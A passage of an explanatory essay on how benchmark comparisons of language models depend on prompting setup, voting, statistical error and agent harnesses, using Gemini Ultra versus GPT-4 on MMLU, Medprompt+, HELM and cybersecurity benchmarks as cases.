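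GPT-4 scored 87.3% with or without the fallback. Either its threshold was so low that the fallback was rarely used, or the greedy answers that replaced low-agreement votes were about as accurate as the votes. In practice, Google compared Ultra using a vote and a fallback with GPT-4 using a vote that the fallback didn't improve.

One shared threshold would have been stricter, but the winner would have depended on its value. At the two extremes, GPT-4 wins by 2.3 points with a plain vote and by a negligible 0.2 with direct answers. At Ultra's own threshold, Ultra would probably win by at least 2.7 points, because GPT-4 would no longer be using its best setting. Separate tuning therefore favored GPT-4 more than applying Ultra's threshold to both models would have. Compared with a plain vote for both, however, the tuned fallback added five points to Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's.

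Tuning one threshold on the 1,540 validation questions that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside probably didn't inflate either score much, so the 2.75 points are a fair result for a method that includes tuning. The plain vote applies the same fixed procedure to both models, and its result is −2.3.

### How much could be chance?

Even with identical setups, a gap between two scores could come from the luck of which questions the exam contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error from that draw, is

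SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

For Ultra's 90.04% on 14,042 questions, this comes to 0.25 percentage points. (The original paper's count of 14,079 gives the same figure.)

Ultra's margin over the 89.8% estimate for human experts is 0.24 points, slightly less than one standard error. If Ultra's accuracy over the whole pool of similar questions were exactly 89.8%, it would score 90.04% or more on about one exam in six. The claim that Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts therefore rests on a margin that chance alone could easily produce. The human estimate also involves guesswork, which makes the comparison less certain still.

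Chance can't account for Ultra's 3.64-point lead over GPT-4. For two scores with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 0.38 points for 90.04% and 86.4%. The lead is more than nine times that, with a 95% interval of about 2.9 to 4.4 points. Ultra's 2.75-point lead under CoT@32 and its 2.70-point deficit with the 5-shot prompt are also too large to be due to chance, at more than six standard errors each. The 0.2-point gap between the greedy scores, however, could easily be due to chance.

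These calculations are cautious in one respect, because they ignore the fact that both models took the same exam. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the luck cancels out. Miller recommends working from the difference on each question, which gives

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* · SE_A · SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' question-by-question results. With *r* = 0.5, the error of the 3.64-point lead falls from 0.38 to 0.27. Outsiders rarely have the results they need to calculate *r*, but there is a shortcut. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of a single score.

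The formulas can also understate the standard error, since they assume that questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated under that assumption. MMLU is built differently, but even if the standard error of 0.38 were tripled, Ultra's reported lead would still be more than three standard errors.

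What counts as chance also depends on the claim. In its document AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's exact questions from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. On MMLU's own 14,042 questions, Ultra got about 34 more right than a score of 89.8% requires, and the only chance involved is the randomness in the model's sampled answers. But the claim that Ultra outperforms experts is interesting only if it extends to similar questions, and then the 0.25-point error applies.

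Faulty questions are a separate source of error, and adding more questions of the same quality wouldn't reduce it. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions are faulty, which is about 910. Ultra's reported lead over GPT-4 is 511 questions, and its lead under CoT@32 is 386. To explain the smaller lead entirely, the faulty questions would have to favor Ultra by a net 386 out of 910. That is unlikely if they lower both models' scores about equally, but less so if one model has memorised more of the exam. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which may mean that they had learned the faulty answer key.

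The comparison with humans is far more fragile. Ultra's margin is 34 questions, and more than 25 times that many questions are faulty. The human estimate also comes largely from real exams, so it doesn't account for the marks an expert would lose by answering correctly when the answer key is wrong.

### When one of the scores is missing

Launch documents seldom have all four scores. *Gemini* gives no voted score for GPT-4V on the image benchmark MMMU, so the reported 5.6-point lead (62.4% for Ultra with voting, 56.8% for GPT-4V with one attempt) can be split in only one way. Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt, so the split is 2.6 points for the model and 3.0 points for the effect of voting on Ultra.

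GPT-4V's score with voting is missing, but it would exceed Ultra's only if voting added more than 5.6 points, the full reported lead. Voting raised Ultra's own overall score by 3.0 points, which suggests that Ultra would probably stay ahead. In any mismatched comparison, the rival would overtake the leader only if the leader's setup raised the rival's score by more than the reported lead, and the reader has to judge whether a gain that large is plausible.

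That judgment is less certain than it looks, though. The later version of *Gemini* breaks the MMMU scores down by discipline, and Ultra's gain from voting ranges from zero in humanities and social science to 6.0 points in business. In business, GPT-4V leads by 59.3% to 56.7% when both models get one attempt, but voting raises Ultra's score to 62.7%, which puts it ahead. The Gemini Team reported that Ultra beat the previous best result in five of six disciplines. With one attempt each, Ultra beats GPT-4V in four.

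Estimating a model's missing score by borrowing the setup effect from the other model can give a badly wrong result. On MMLU, Ultra gained 6.34 points with CoT@32. Adding that gain to GPT-4's 86.4% gives an estimate of 92.7%, which would put GPT-4 ahead by 2.7 points. When Google tested GPT-4 with CoT@32, it scored 87.29% and trailed Ultra by about the same amount.

Borrowing would work if model effects and setup effects simply added up, and there is some evidence that they sometimes do. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) fits 20 SWE-bench leaderboard scores, from ten harnesses and seven models, using one number per harness and one per model. The fit accounts for 98.9% of the variation. If that held in general, the two ways of splitting a lead would nearly always agree. But the fit has 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores, so it would match them closely even if the effects didn't add up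 very well.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested this more directly and found the opposite. It reran several models in different coding harnesses and compared the difference between harnesses with the difference between two runs of the same harness. Averaged over models, Claude Code and a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent scored within two points of each other on the larger set of tasks. But one gap between harnesses reached 14 points over two runs, and the paper concludes that a harness difference measured on one model does not carry over to another. The same caution applies to splitting a lead on a newer agent benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3.

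It is better to run the missing test, but it has to be the right one. *Steering at the Frontier*, Microsoft's reply to Google's launch, describes a test of GPT-4 with Medprompt+, which combines answers from many calls to the model and uses the model's confidence in each candidate answer. GPT-4 scored 90.10%, against Ultra's 90.04%. Microsoft's work across several benchmarks took a couple of days in total.

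This showed that GPT-4 could reach Ultra's headline score, but the comparison was as mismatched as Google's. Microsoft's lead was 0.06 points, or about eight questions. GPT-4 trails Ultra by 2.75 points when both use CoT@32, so the model part of the lead is −2.75 and the setup part, from switching GPT-4 from CoT@32 to Medprompt+, is +2.81. The lead could also be split by comparing both models under Medprompt+, but Ultra's score with Medprompt+ is missing.

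The version of GPT-4 may have changed too. Microsoft's chart labels it GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 release. Microsoft measured 68.4% on the MATH benchmark without any worked examples, while Google had measured 52.9% with four. If the two companies tested different versions, part of the 2.81 points is a model effect and the split is wrong. A rerun has to control the model version as carefully as the prompt.

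A company without access to a rival's model can still run its own model under the rival's published setup. Google did this when it gave Ultra the 5-shot prompt, and that test alone would have shown that Ultra's lead depended on the setup.

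## Choosing the quantity: common setup, typical use or best effort

In Google's MMLU results, GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra with the 5-shot prompt, and Gemini Ultra scored higher with CoT@32. Which result matters depends on whether a reader wants the score to measure performance under a common setup, in typical use or with best effort.

### Three definitions

As before, *S*(*m*, *e*) is the score of model *m* under setup *e*. A common-setup score is

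*C*(*m*) = *S*(*m*, *e*₀),

where *e*₀ is one fixed setup that the tester applies to every model. A typical-use score is an average over the setups that people actually use,

*T*(*m*) = Σ *w*(*e*) · *S*(*m*, *e*),

where *w*(*e*) is the share of all use that happens under setup *e*, so the weights add up to 1. A best-effort score is

*M*(*m*, *B*) = the maximum of *S*(*m*, *e*) over every setup *e* that a tester can find and run within a budget *B*.

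Suppose 70% of a model's users just type their question, which gives 82% accuracy, and the other 30% also ask for step-by-step reasoning, which gives 86%. The typical-use score *T* is 0.7 × 82 + 0.3 × 86 = 83.2%. If a vote over 32 samples gives 90% but no user runs one, it has no effect on *T*. It counts towards the best-effort score *M* if the budget covers 32 samples.

The best-effort score can't be lower than the common-setup score as long as *e*₀ is within the budget. The typical-use score can be higher or lower than the common-setup score.

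Google's headline compared a best-effort score with a common-setup score. Google designed CoT@32 to raise accuracy and tuned its threshold, so 90.0% is an estimate of *M* for Ultra, though how much Google searched for a better setup is unknown. OpenAI's 86.4% is an estimate of *C* for GPT-4, with the conventional 5-shot prompt as *e*₀.

The 5-shot score doesn't measure typical use, although 5-shot is the normal way for testers to run MMLU. Someone who asks a chatbot how glucose gets into a muscle cell doesn't paste in five solved biology questions first, and usually has no list of four options to offer. They read a paragraph of explanation, while the tester compares only the probabilities of four letters.

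### Who needs which quantity

A person choosing a chatbot for an office needs the typical-use score, weighted to match the people who will use it. When a company builds a model into a product, its engineers write one prompt, insert each customer's input into it, and can spend a week finding the wording that suits the model. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing models by their best prompts in this case. The best-effort score the company uses should involve no more tuning than its own engineers can do.

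A common setup is usually best for a researcher tracking progress over several years. If *e*₀ stays the same, a rise in the score has to come from the models or from exam questions leaking into their training data. But a setup can go out of date.

A safety assessor who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs the best-effort score. An average over ordinary users would be falsely reassuring, because one person with an effective setup can cause the harm even if the model performs badly for everyone else. The test budget should be at least as large as the budget of the most capable person the assessor is worried about.

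### Typical and maximum performance in psychology

Psychologists have made a similar distinction about people since at least 1960, when Lee Cronbach separated measures of typical and maximum performance. Exams with right and wrong answers measure maximum performance, while questionnaires about habits and preferences measure typical performance.

In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the idea to supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned and the number of voided entries per shift. For maximum performance, they measured speed and accuracy in several short timed sessions. The two measures were only weakly related, so a manager could have learned little from the timed sessions about who was fastest on an ordinary shift. Later research found that the strength of the relationship varies with task complexity and how researchers measure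 performance.

They attributed this to motivation. In a maximum-performance situation, people know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and need to keep it up only briefly. Everyone tries hard, so differences in their results come mostly from ability. On an ordinary day, people also differ in how hard they try. Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007) with 138 people who spent an hour and a half looking up product prices on two retailers' websites. Under maximum-performance conditions, motivation rose and its correlation with results fell, while knowledge and skill became better predictors.

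The comparison with AI models is useful up to a point. A customer who buys a model because of its launch score may be disappointed for the same reason as an employer who hires someone because of an interview. Sackett later refined the definition of maximum performance to mean what a person can produce on demand, and this also applies well to models. If a player can make seven of ten free throws when he concentrates and once makes ten in a row by luck, his maximum performance is still seven. Likewise, a tester who tries 200 prompts and reports the best score has probably picked a prompt that was partly lucky, and should rerun it on new questions.

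The comparison fails on the main point of the psychologists' theory, because a model has no motivation that declines during a long shift, and its "reasoning effort" is a setting that somebody chooses. The gap between a model's typical-use and best-effort scores comes from what people do with the model. Maximum-performance conditions remove the effect of uneven motivation from cashiers' results, leaving something closer to ability alone, whereas a best-effort test of a model adds the effects of the tester's skill and money.

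Model testers have one large advantage over psychologists because they can run the same unchanged model under every setup they list. A person would learn, tire or quit well before working through 200 sets of instructions.

### Microsoft's reply and the budget behind a best effort

Microsoft's reply to the Gemini launch, in which GPT-4 scored 90.10% on MMLU against Ultra's 90.04%, shows how much a best-effort score depends on its budget. The method grew out of Medprompt, which Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, had developed at Microsoft for medical exams. It works as follows:

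1. Before the exam, GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each of a set of training questions. The software keeps only the questions that GPT-4 got right.
2. For each exam question, the software finds the five stored questions closest to it in meaning, by comparing numerical representations of the texts.
3. The prompt shows these five questions with GPT-4's own reasoning and answers, followed by the exam question.
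4. GPT-4 reasons and answers five times, with the options in a new random order each time. This offsets any tendency to favor a particular letter.
5. The most frequent answer wins.

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* shows the effect of adding these ingredients one at a time on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.7% with no examples, 83.9% with random examples, 87.3% once the examples included reasoning, 88.4% with the closest examples in place of random ones, and 90.2% with the shuffled vote. Nori and colleagues caution that the ingredients interact, so the gain from each would differ if they were added in another order. With fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples included its own reasoning and 83.8% when they included reasoning written by clinical experts.

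On the full MMLU, the original Medprompt brought GPT-4 to 89.1%, almost a point short of Ultra. Microsoft then raised the number of calls per question from five to 20, which added less than half a point. *promptbase*, Microsoft's public collection of prompting scripts, describes the last step, a new method called Medprompt+. The engineers had noticed that Medprompt did relatively badly on certain MMLU topics, and suspected that long reasoning was hurting performance on simple factual questions. They added ten short prompts for direct answers and a screening call to GPT-4 to check whether the question needs a scratch pad. If the result is yes, the software doubles the weight of the reasoned answers in the vote, and if no, it halves it.

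| GPT-4 setup on MMLU | Calls per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot prompt | 1 | 86.4% |
| Medprompt | 5 | 89.1% |
| Medprompt with a larger vote | 20 | 89.56% |
| Medprompt+ | 31 | 90.10% |

The chart in Microsoft's post labels the last setup "@ 31", which fits 20 reasoned answers, ten direct ones and one screening call. The 86.4% matches the score OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, so part of the increase to 89.1% may be due to the newer version Microsoft used.

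Every row of this table is a best-effort score for GPT-4 at some budget, and the comparison with Ultra depends on which budget the reader allows. GPT-4 is about half a point behind at 20 calls per question and has caught up at 31. Each additional correct answer also takes more calls as the budget grows. Going from five calls per question to 20 added about 210,000 calls over the whole exam and produced roughly 65 more correct answers, or one for every 3,300 calls.

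The best-effort score is useless without limits on the setup. Nori and colleagues note that a prompt containing a lookup table of the exam's questions would do much better on those questions than on new ones. If such a table is allowed, any model that can copy a letter from its prompt has a best-effort score near 100%. So the tester has to state which setups are allowed and how much computing they may use.

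In the original Medprompt paper, Nori and colleagues guarded against milder forms of the same problem by setting aside a random 20% of each medical benchmark and not looking at it while they designed the prompt. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had probably not fitted the prompt to the questions they could see. Microsoft describes no such check for Medprompt+, which its engineers designed after seeing where the older method did badly on MMLU. Medprompt+ beat Ultra by about eight questions, and a little accidental fitting would be enough to produce that margin.

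Ordinary customers also couldn't use Medprompt+ to reach 90.10% in December 2023, however much they spent. The method relies on confidence figures that OpenAI's public interface didn't yet supply.

Microsoft's post also distinguishes this "maximal" performance from performance with simple prompts, which most of its other scores use. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 95.27% without examples, against 94.4% for Ultra with a vote over 32 chains. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 87.8% zero-shot, whereas Google's table had listed it at 67.0%, also labelled zero-shot. A newer version of GPT-4 probably explains most of that difference. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*, the mostly small differences between the models would hardly matter in practice and mainly served publicity. That is right about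 MMLU, where the difference was 0.06 points, but less convincing for HumanEval, where Ultra trailed by 13 points.

### When worked examples began to hurt

Less than a year later, several of the researchers behind Medprompt repeated the medical tests with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples, well above the 90.2% that GPT-4 had reached with the whole of Medprompt. Giving o1-preview five examples lowered its MedQA score significantly. Across all the benchmarks, examples lowered scores on average, though they sometimes helped. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and a majority vote helped on every benchmark.

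This affects all three quantities. A 5-shot prompt that was a reasonable common setup in 2020 lowered a leading model's score in 2024, so a long-running comparison that kept it would have understated the progress. Few people used 5-shot prompts, so the harm to typical use would have been small. An engineer looking for o1-preview's best effort would have dropped the examples and kept the vote. Microsoft estimated that running the full set of MedQA questions cost about $5 for GPT-4o with examples (which scored 88%), $50 for GPT-4o with Medprompt (92%), and $500 for o1-preview with a vote of five (96%).

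Including examples in the prompt can also lower small models' scores. *Small Model Syndrome* tested the components of Medprompt on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model's best MedQA score, 64.03%, came from asking for step-by-step reasoning with no examples, and every version with examples scored lower.

### Measuring the average and the maximum over prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues estimated an average and a maximum for 16 open models. They used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the faulty ones by hand, and had about 240 left per task for a set of simple word puzzles and about 175 per task for a harder reasoning benchmark. They tested each paraphrase on 100 questions. (Only the 11 largest models took the harder benchmark.) With *I* as the set of paraphrases for a task, their two basic measures are

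MaxP = the highest score over all instructions in *I*,

AvgP = the average score over all instructions in *I*.

They also combine the two by multiplying MaxP by "saturation", which is 1 − (MaxP − AvgP). Saturation is high when a model does about as well with an average instruction as with its best one. They suggest the combined score for choosing a model for a general chatbot, which has to be capable and cope with whatever people type.

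The measures can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct had a MaxP of 0.74 and an AvgP of 0.17. The gap of 0.57 gives a saturation of 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 and a combined score of about 0.32. Some of the gap is luck. If 200 prompts all had a true accuracy of 17%, the best of them would still score about ten points above that on 100 questions, assuming independent errors. That leaves more than 40 points that luck doesn't explain.

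Rankings also changed. For most tasks, the three best models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the three best by average or maximum score. Changing "Write a word that excludes the letter" to "Write a word that lacks the letter" lowered Flan-T5-large's score from 54% to 12% and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's from 19% to 81%. In 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two instructions with the same meaning under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders.

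They ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 72.5% of cases, the benchmark's original instruction gave a higher score than the estimated average over paraphrases. For the oldest model, davinci, the advantage averaged 21 points. At least for these models and tasks, then, the common-setup score usually overstated the average.

AvgP is only a rough stand-in for typical use. It gives equal weight to paraphrases written by GPT-3.5, whereas *T* requires the prompts people actually write, in their real proportions. A *T* that is accurate for one group of users may also be wrong for another. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research in which models performed differently for people who write in dialect or use unusual phrasing. To do much better than AvgP, a company would need logs of its own users' requests, marked for correctness.

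### Measuring the best score as a function of search

The weakness of MaxP, as of every best-effort score, is that it grows with the number of prompts tried. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) propose reporting a curve instead of a single maximum. They wrote about hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model, but the mathematics works equally well for prompts.

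Suppose a tester has tried some setups at random and recorded the scores. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of those scores that are *v* or lower, and *F*⁻(*v*) the share strictly below *v*. The best of *n* random tries is *v* or lower only if all *n* tries are, which has probability *F*(*v*)ⁿ. The expected best score after *n* tries is therefore

Σ *v* · [*F*(*v*)ⁿ − *F*⁻(*v*)ⁿ],

with the sum taken over the different scores observed. For *n* = 1 this is the plain average, so the curve starts at something like AvgP and climbs towards MaxP.

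Two hypothetical models are each tested with four prompts. Model A's scores (70, 74, 78 and 90) vary much more than Model B's (80, 81, 82 and 83).

| Number of tries | A, formula above | B, formula above | A, no repeats | B, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| 2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| 4 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 90.0 | 83.0 |

B is better for someone who will try one prompt, but A is better for someone who will try four. Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real data. They tuned two programs that classify the sentiment of film reviews, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score with up to about ten settings, and a neural network had the higher expected score with more.

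The last two columns are included because *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula is biased and tends to give estimates that are too low. The formula allows the same setup to come up twice in *n* tries, which wastes a try. Averaging over every group of *n* different setups removes the bias. With only four prompts per model, the correction is large enough to change which model leads after two tries.

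Both versions assume that the tester picks setups at random. For Medprompt+, engineers instead looked at the weak topics, guessed at a cause and designed a fix. An expert searching this way may need far fewer tries than the curve implies. Another expert might never think of the same fix, which is why Dodge and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible kind. The curve probably understates what a specialist would get, though it describes a patient amateur's results well.

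### How much wording still matters for reasoning models

The models in *State of What Art?* date from 2023 or earlier, and the open ones had at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Many of the largest reported effects of prompt wording come from models of that period. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), for example, cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model from 2023. Strict marking may also have exaggerated some of the effects. On two of its three benchmarks, *State of What Art?* counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a model could lose points for a correct answer if the prompt changed the answer's format.

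For models that reason before answering, recent evidence mostly points to smaller effects. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a small reasoning model's accuracy on 500 competition maths problems changed only modestly across five paraphrases of its general instructions. *ReasonIF* (2025) found no significant effect of wording on how well three larger reasoning models followed formatting rules while they reasoned, though it didn't measure whether their answers were right. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), telling GPT-5.2 to stay grounded and to hedge when unsure cut the share of its reasoning chains with errors by only four percentage points, a difference of two chains with 50 scenarios per prompt. In Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss on science questions, scores varied no more than chance would predict.

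These are small tests, and most compared a handful of sensible prompts. That is roughly the right range for estimating typical use, but it is little help in estimating the worst case. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews work in which larger models were generally more robust to changes of wording, and work in which high-performing open models still did much worse with the least favorable phrasing, which was hard to predict.

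For a current reasoning model, a lead of several points on a large exam is less likely to come from a lucky phrase in the prompt than it was in 2023, but it can still come from taking more samples. Voting across several sampled answers raised o1-preview's score on every benchmark that Microsoft tried, and someone who asks a chatbot a question once doesn't get that gain.

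## Choosing what to hold equal: one setup for all or each model's own

Testers who agree on what they want to measure can still disagree about what counts as treating two models equally. Under one rule, the tester fixes a setup *e*₀ and runs both models in it. Under the other, each model runs in its own setup, so model A gets *e*_A and model B gets *e*_B. A model's own setup may be the product its customers use or the best one a tester can find, depending on whether the claim concerns typical use or best effort. The two rules give these leads for A:

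one setup: *S*(A, *e*₀) − *S*(B, *e*₀),

own setups: *S*(A, *e*_A) − *S*(B, *e*_B).

The second lead minus the first is

[*S*(A, *e*_A) − *S*(A, *e*₀)] − [*S*(B, *e*_B) − *S*(B, *e*₀)],

which is what A gains from its own setup minus what B gains from its own. If both gain four points, the rules agree. If A gains ten and B gains two, A's lead is eight points larger under the second rule, and the dispute is about whether A deserves credit for those eight points.

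### The argument for one setup

With one setup, the model is the only thing that differs between the two runs, and anyone with the prompt and the software can repeat them. The rule also keeps a developer's skill at prompting out of the score. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, quote the reasoning behind Stanford's HELM project: its founders chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". Fairness is the reason given in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* for running every model in one plain command-line harness. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.)

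All of this assumes that the fixed setup helps or hinders every model about equally.

The rule's best-known application is the MMLU rerun by Mai and Liang, which put Claude 2.1 behind Mixtral 8x22B. Mai and Liang distrusted published scores for several reasons. Some developers had used non-standard prompting, as Google did for its Gemini launch, and outside researchers had measured lower scores than the developers had. Many papers left out prompt details, and most developers didn't report using public testing software. OpenAI and Google had also tested internal versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders couldn't get.

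Mai and Liang gave every model the same worked examples, used every test question, and published every prompt and answer. They had each model write out the letter of its answer because many companies' interfaces no longer supplied the probabilities that the original method compares.

For 18 of the 25 models, the new score was within two points of the developer's. The other seven scored lower, and six of them were closed models. All eight closed models in the table scored lower than reported, by 3.1 points on average, with GPT-4 falling from 86.4% to 82.4%. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher than reported on average. Compared with the common setup, the published scores therefore favored closed models over open ones by about three and a half points. Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn led Meta's Llama 3 70B by 1.7 points in the published scores and trailed it by 0.7 in the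 rerun.

The closed developers did not necessarily inflate their scores. Mai and Liang tested the June 2023 release of GPT-4, which may have differed from the version OpenAI tested. The prompt may also have suited some models better than others. Claude 3 kept replying in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter. Although they aimed to use one setup for all models, they ended up with three versions of the prompt.

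### When one prompt suits some models better

Aali and colleagues tested how much HELM's rankings depend on its choice of prompt. They took six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B) and seven benchmarks of general and medical questions, and ran each combination with five prompting methods:

1. HELM's own prompt, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
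2. The same instruction in the format of DSPy, a tool that builds and tunes prompts automatically.
3. The DSPy prompt with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
4. A prompt with up to three worked examples. DSPy collects answers that the model got right on training questions, tries random sets of them, and keeps the set that scores best on separate validation questions.
5. A prompt in which DSPy searches over rewritten instructions as well as examples.

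With each model's best prompt, scores rose by about six points on average and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The average lead of the top model, o3-mini, over the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shrank from six points to three.

At first sight, this is a strong argument for giving each model its own prompt. But nearly all of the gain came from asking for reasoning, which a tester can do with one prompt for everyone. The six models averaged 60.5% with HELM's prompt and 66.2% when all of them got the step-by-step prompt. Picking the best of the five methods for each model brings the average to only 66.6%. Three reversals that Aali and colleagues highlight also appear when both models get the step-by-step prompt:

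| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step prompt for both | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 79.7 / 76.2 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.2 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

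The MMLU-Pro reversal is weak evidence because each of those scores has a margin of error of two or three points. The MedCalc-Bench row is more interesting because OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before it answers, whatever the prompt, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as tested, did so only when asked. HELM gave both models the same prompt, but only o3-mini worked through the calculation, and it led by 13 points. The lead disappeared once Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked through the calculation too.

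Tuning each model's prompt separately has its own risks. The search over instructions and examples lowered Llama 3.3's score on MMLU-Pro to 56.5%, from 64.7% with HELM's plain prompt and 68.5% with the step-by-step one. DSPy had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, so it may have chosen a prompt that did well on them by chance. Aali and colleagues also warn that their results could encourage developers to tune prompts for leaderboards. This would be easy, since a single tuning run cost less than $10.

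A fixed setup can also stop a model from answering at all. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten models through each benchmark's original setup and then through a standardised one of their own. Several of the original setups contained a detail that was harmless to most models but ruinous to between one and four of the ten:

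- RedSage-Bench stops the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning, so the software cut it off before it had answered any question, and it scored 0%. Without that rule, and with enough room to finish its reasoning, it scored 85.9%.
- SecEval allows five tokens for the answer. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects limits below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the marking software found a few correct letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.
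- CyberMetric shows the answer format as "ANSWER: X", which threw off four models. Gemma-4 copied the X and scored 4.0%. It scored 95.2% in the standardised setup.

Under the standardised setup, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The tenth, GPT-5.4, counts as stable only because the ranking appears to use its repaired SecEval score. With its unrepaired score of 0.3%, it would have climbed from last place to first. Berriche and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the original and standardised orders, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a complete reversal. It was −0.47 on a 100-question security section of MMLU, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

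Much of this reshuffling comes from repairing runs that had failed outright, so it is weak evidence of how far rankings move between two setups that both work. The failures do show that testers have to read the raw answers before trusting a common setup. A score of 0.3% from a leading model should make anyone suspicious, but a fault that lowers a model's score by eight points could easily go unnoticed.

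The standardised setup deals with the problem by applying the same rules to every model instead of the same exact text. Every model gets the same questions in the chat format its developer trained it on, with enough output length to finish answering. A fixed judge model then reads the answer, however it is phrased. This applies systematically what Mai and Liang did for Claude. A reasonable test is whether an adjustment only helps the software pose the question and read the answer. Adding "Answer with only a single letter" passes this test, but adding worked examples for one model would not.

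Evaluators must still choose how to score the answers, and that choice can change which model leads. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 leads Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% when software searches the written answer for a letter in the expected form. Gemma-4 leads by 86.6% to 59.2% when software compares the probabilities of the options. When a judge reads the answers, Qwen3.6 averages 87.3% and Gemma-4 86.9%. All three setups are common. Berriche and colleagues call their own choices defensible but not unique. That seems right, but the case for the judge is stronger here because the benchmark is supposed to test security knowledge, not formatting.

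### The argument for each model's own setup

The case for testing each model in its own setup is stronger for agents, because their setup includes a harness. Programmers who use Claude to write code often do so through Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and a score from another harness may be a poor guide to the results they will get. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, says of the SWE-bench leaderboard that using the same system prompt for every model is important for a fair comparison but leaves the quality of the different harnesses unmeasured. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

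Developers can also train a model to work with a particular harness, and a harness meant to be neutral can then put that model at a disadvantage. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites research in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less.

The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models in shared harnesses, ran into what may be the same problem with CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results from a paper's code and data. Their post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares their shared harness, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code:

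| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

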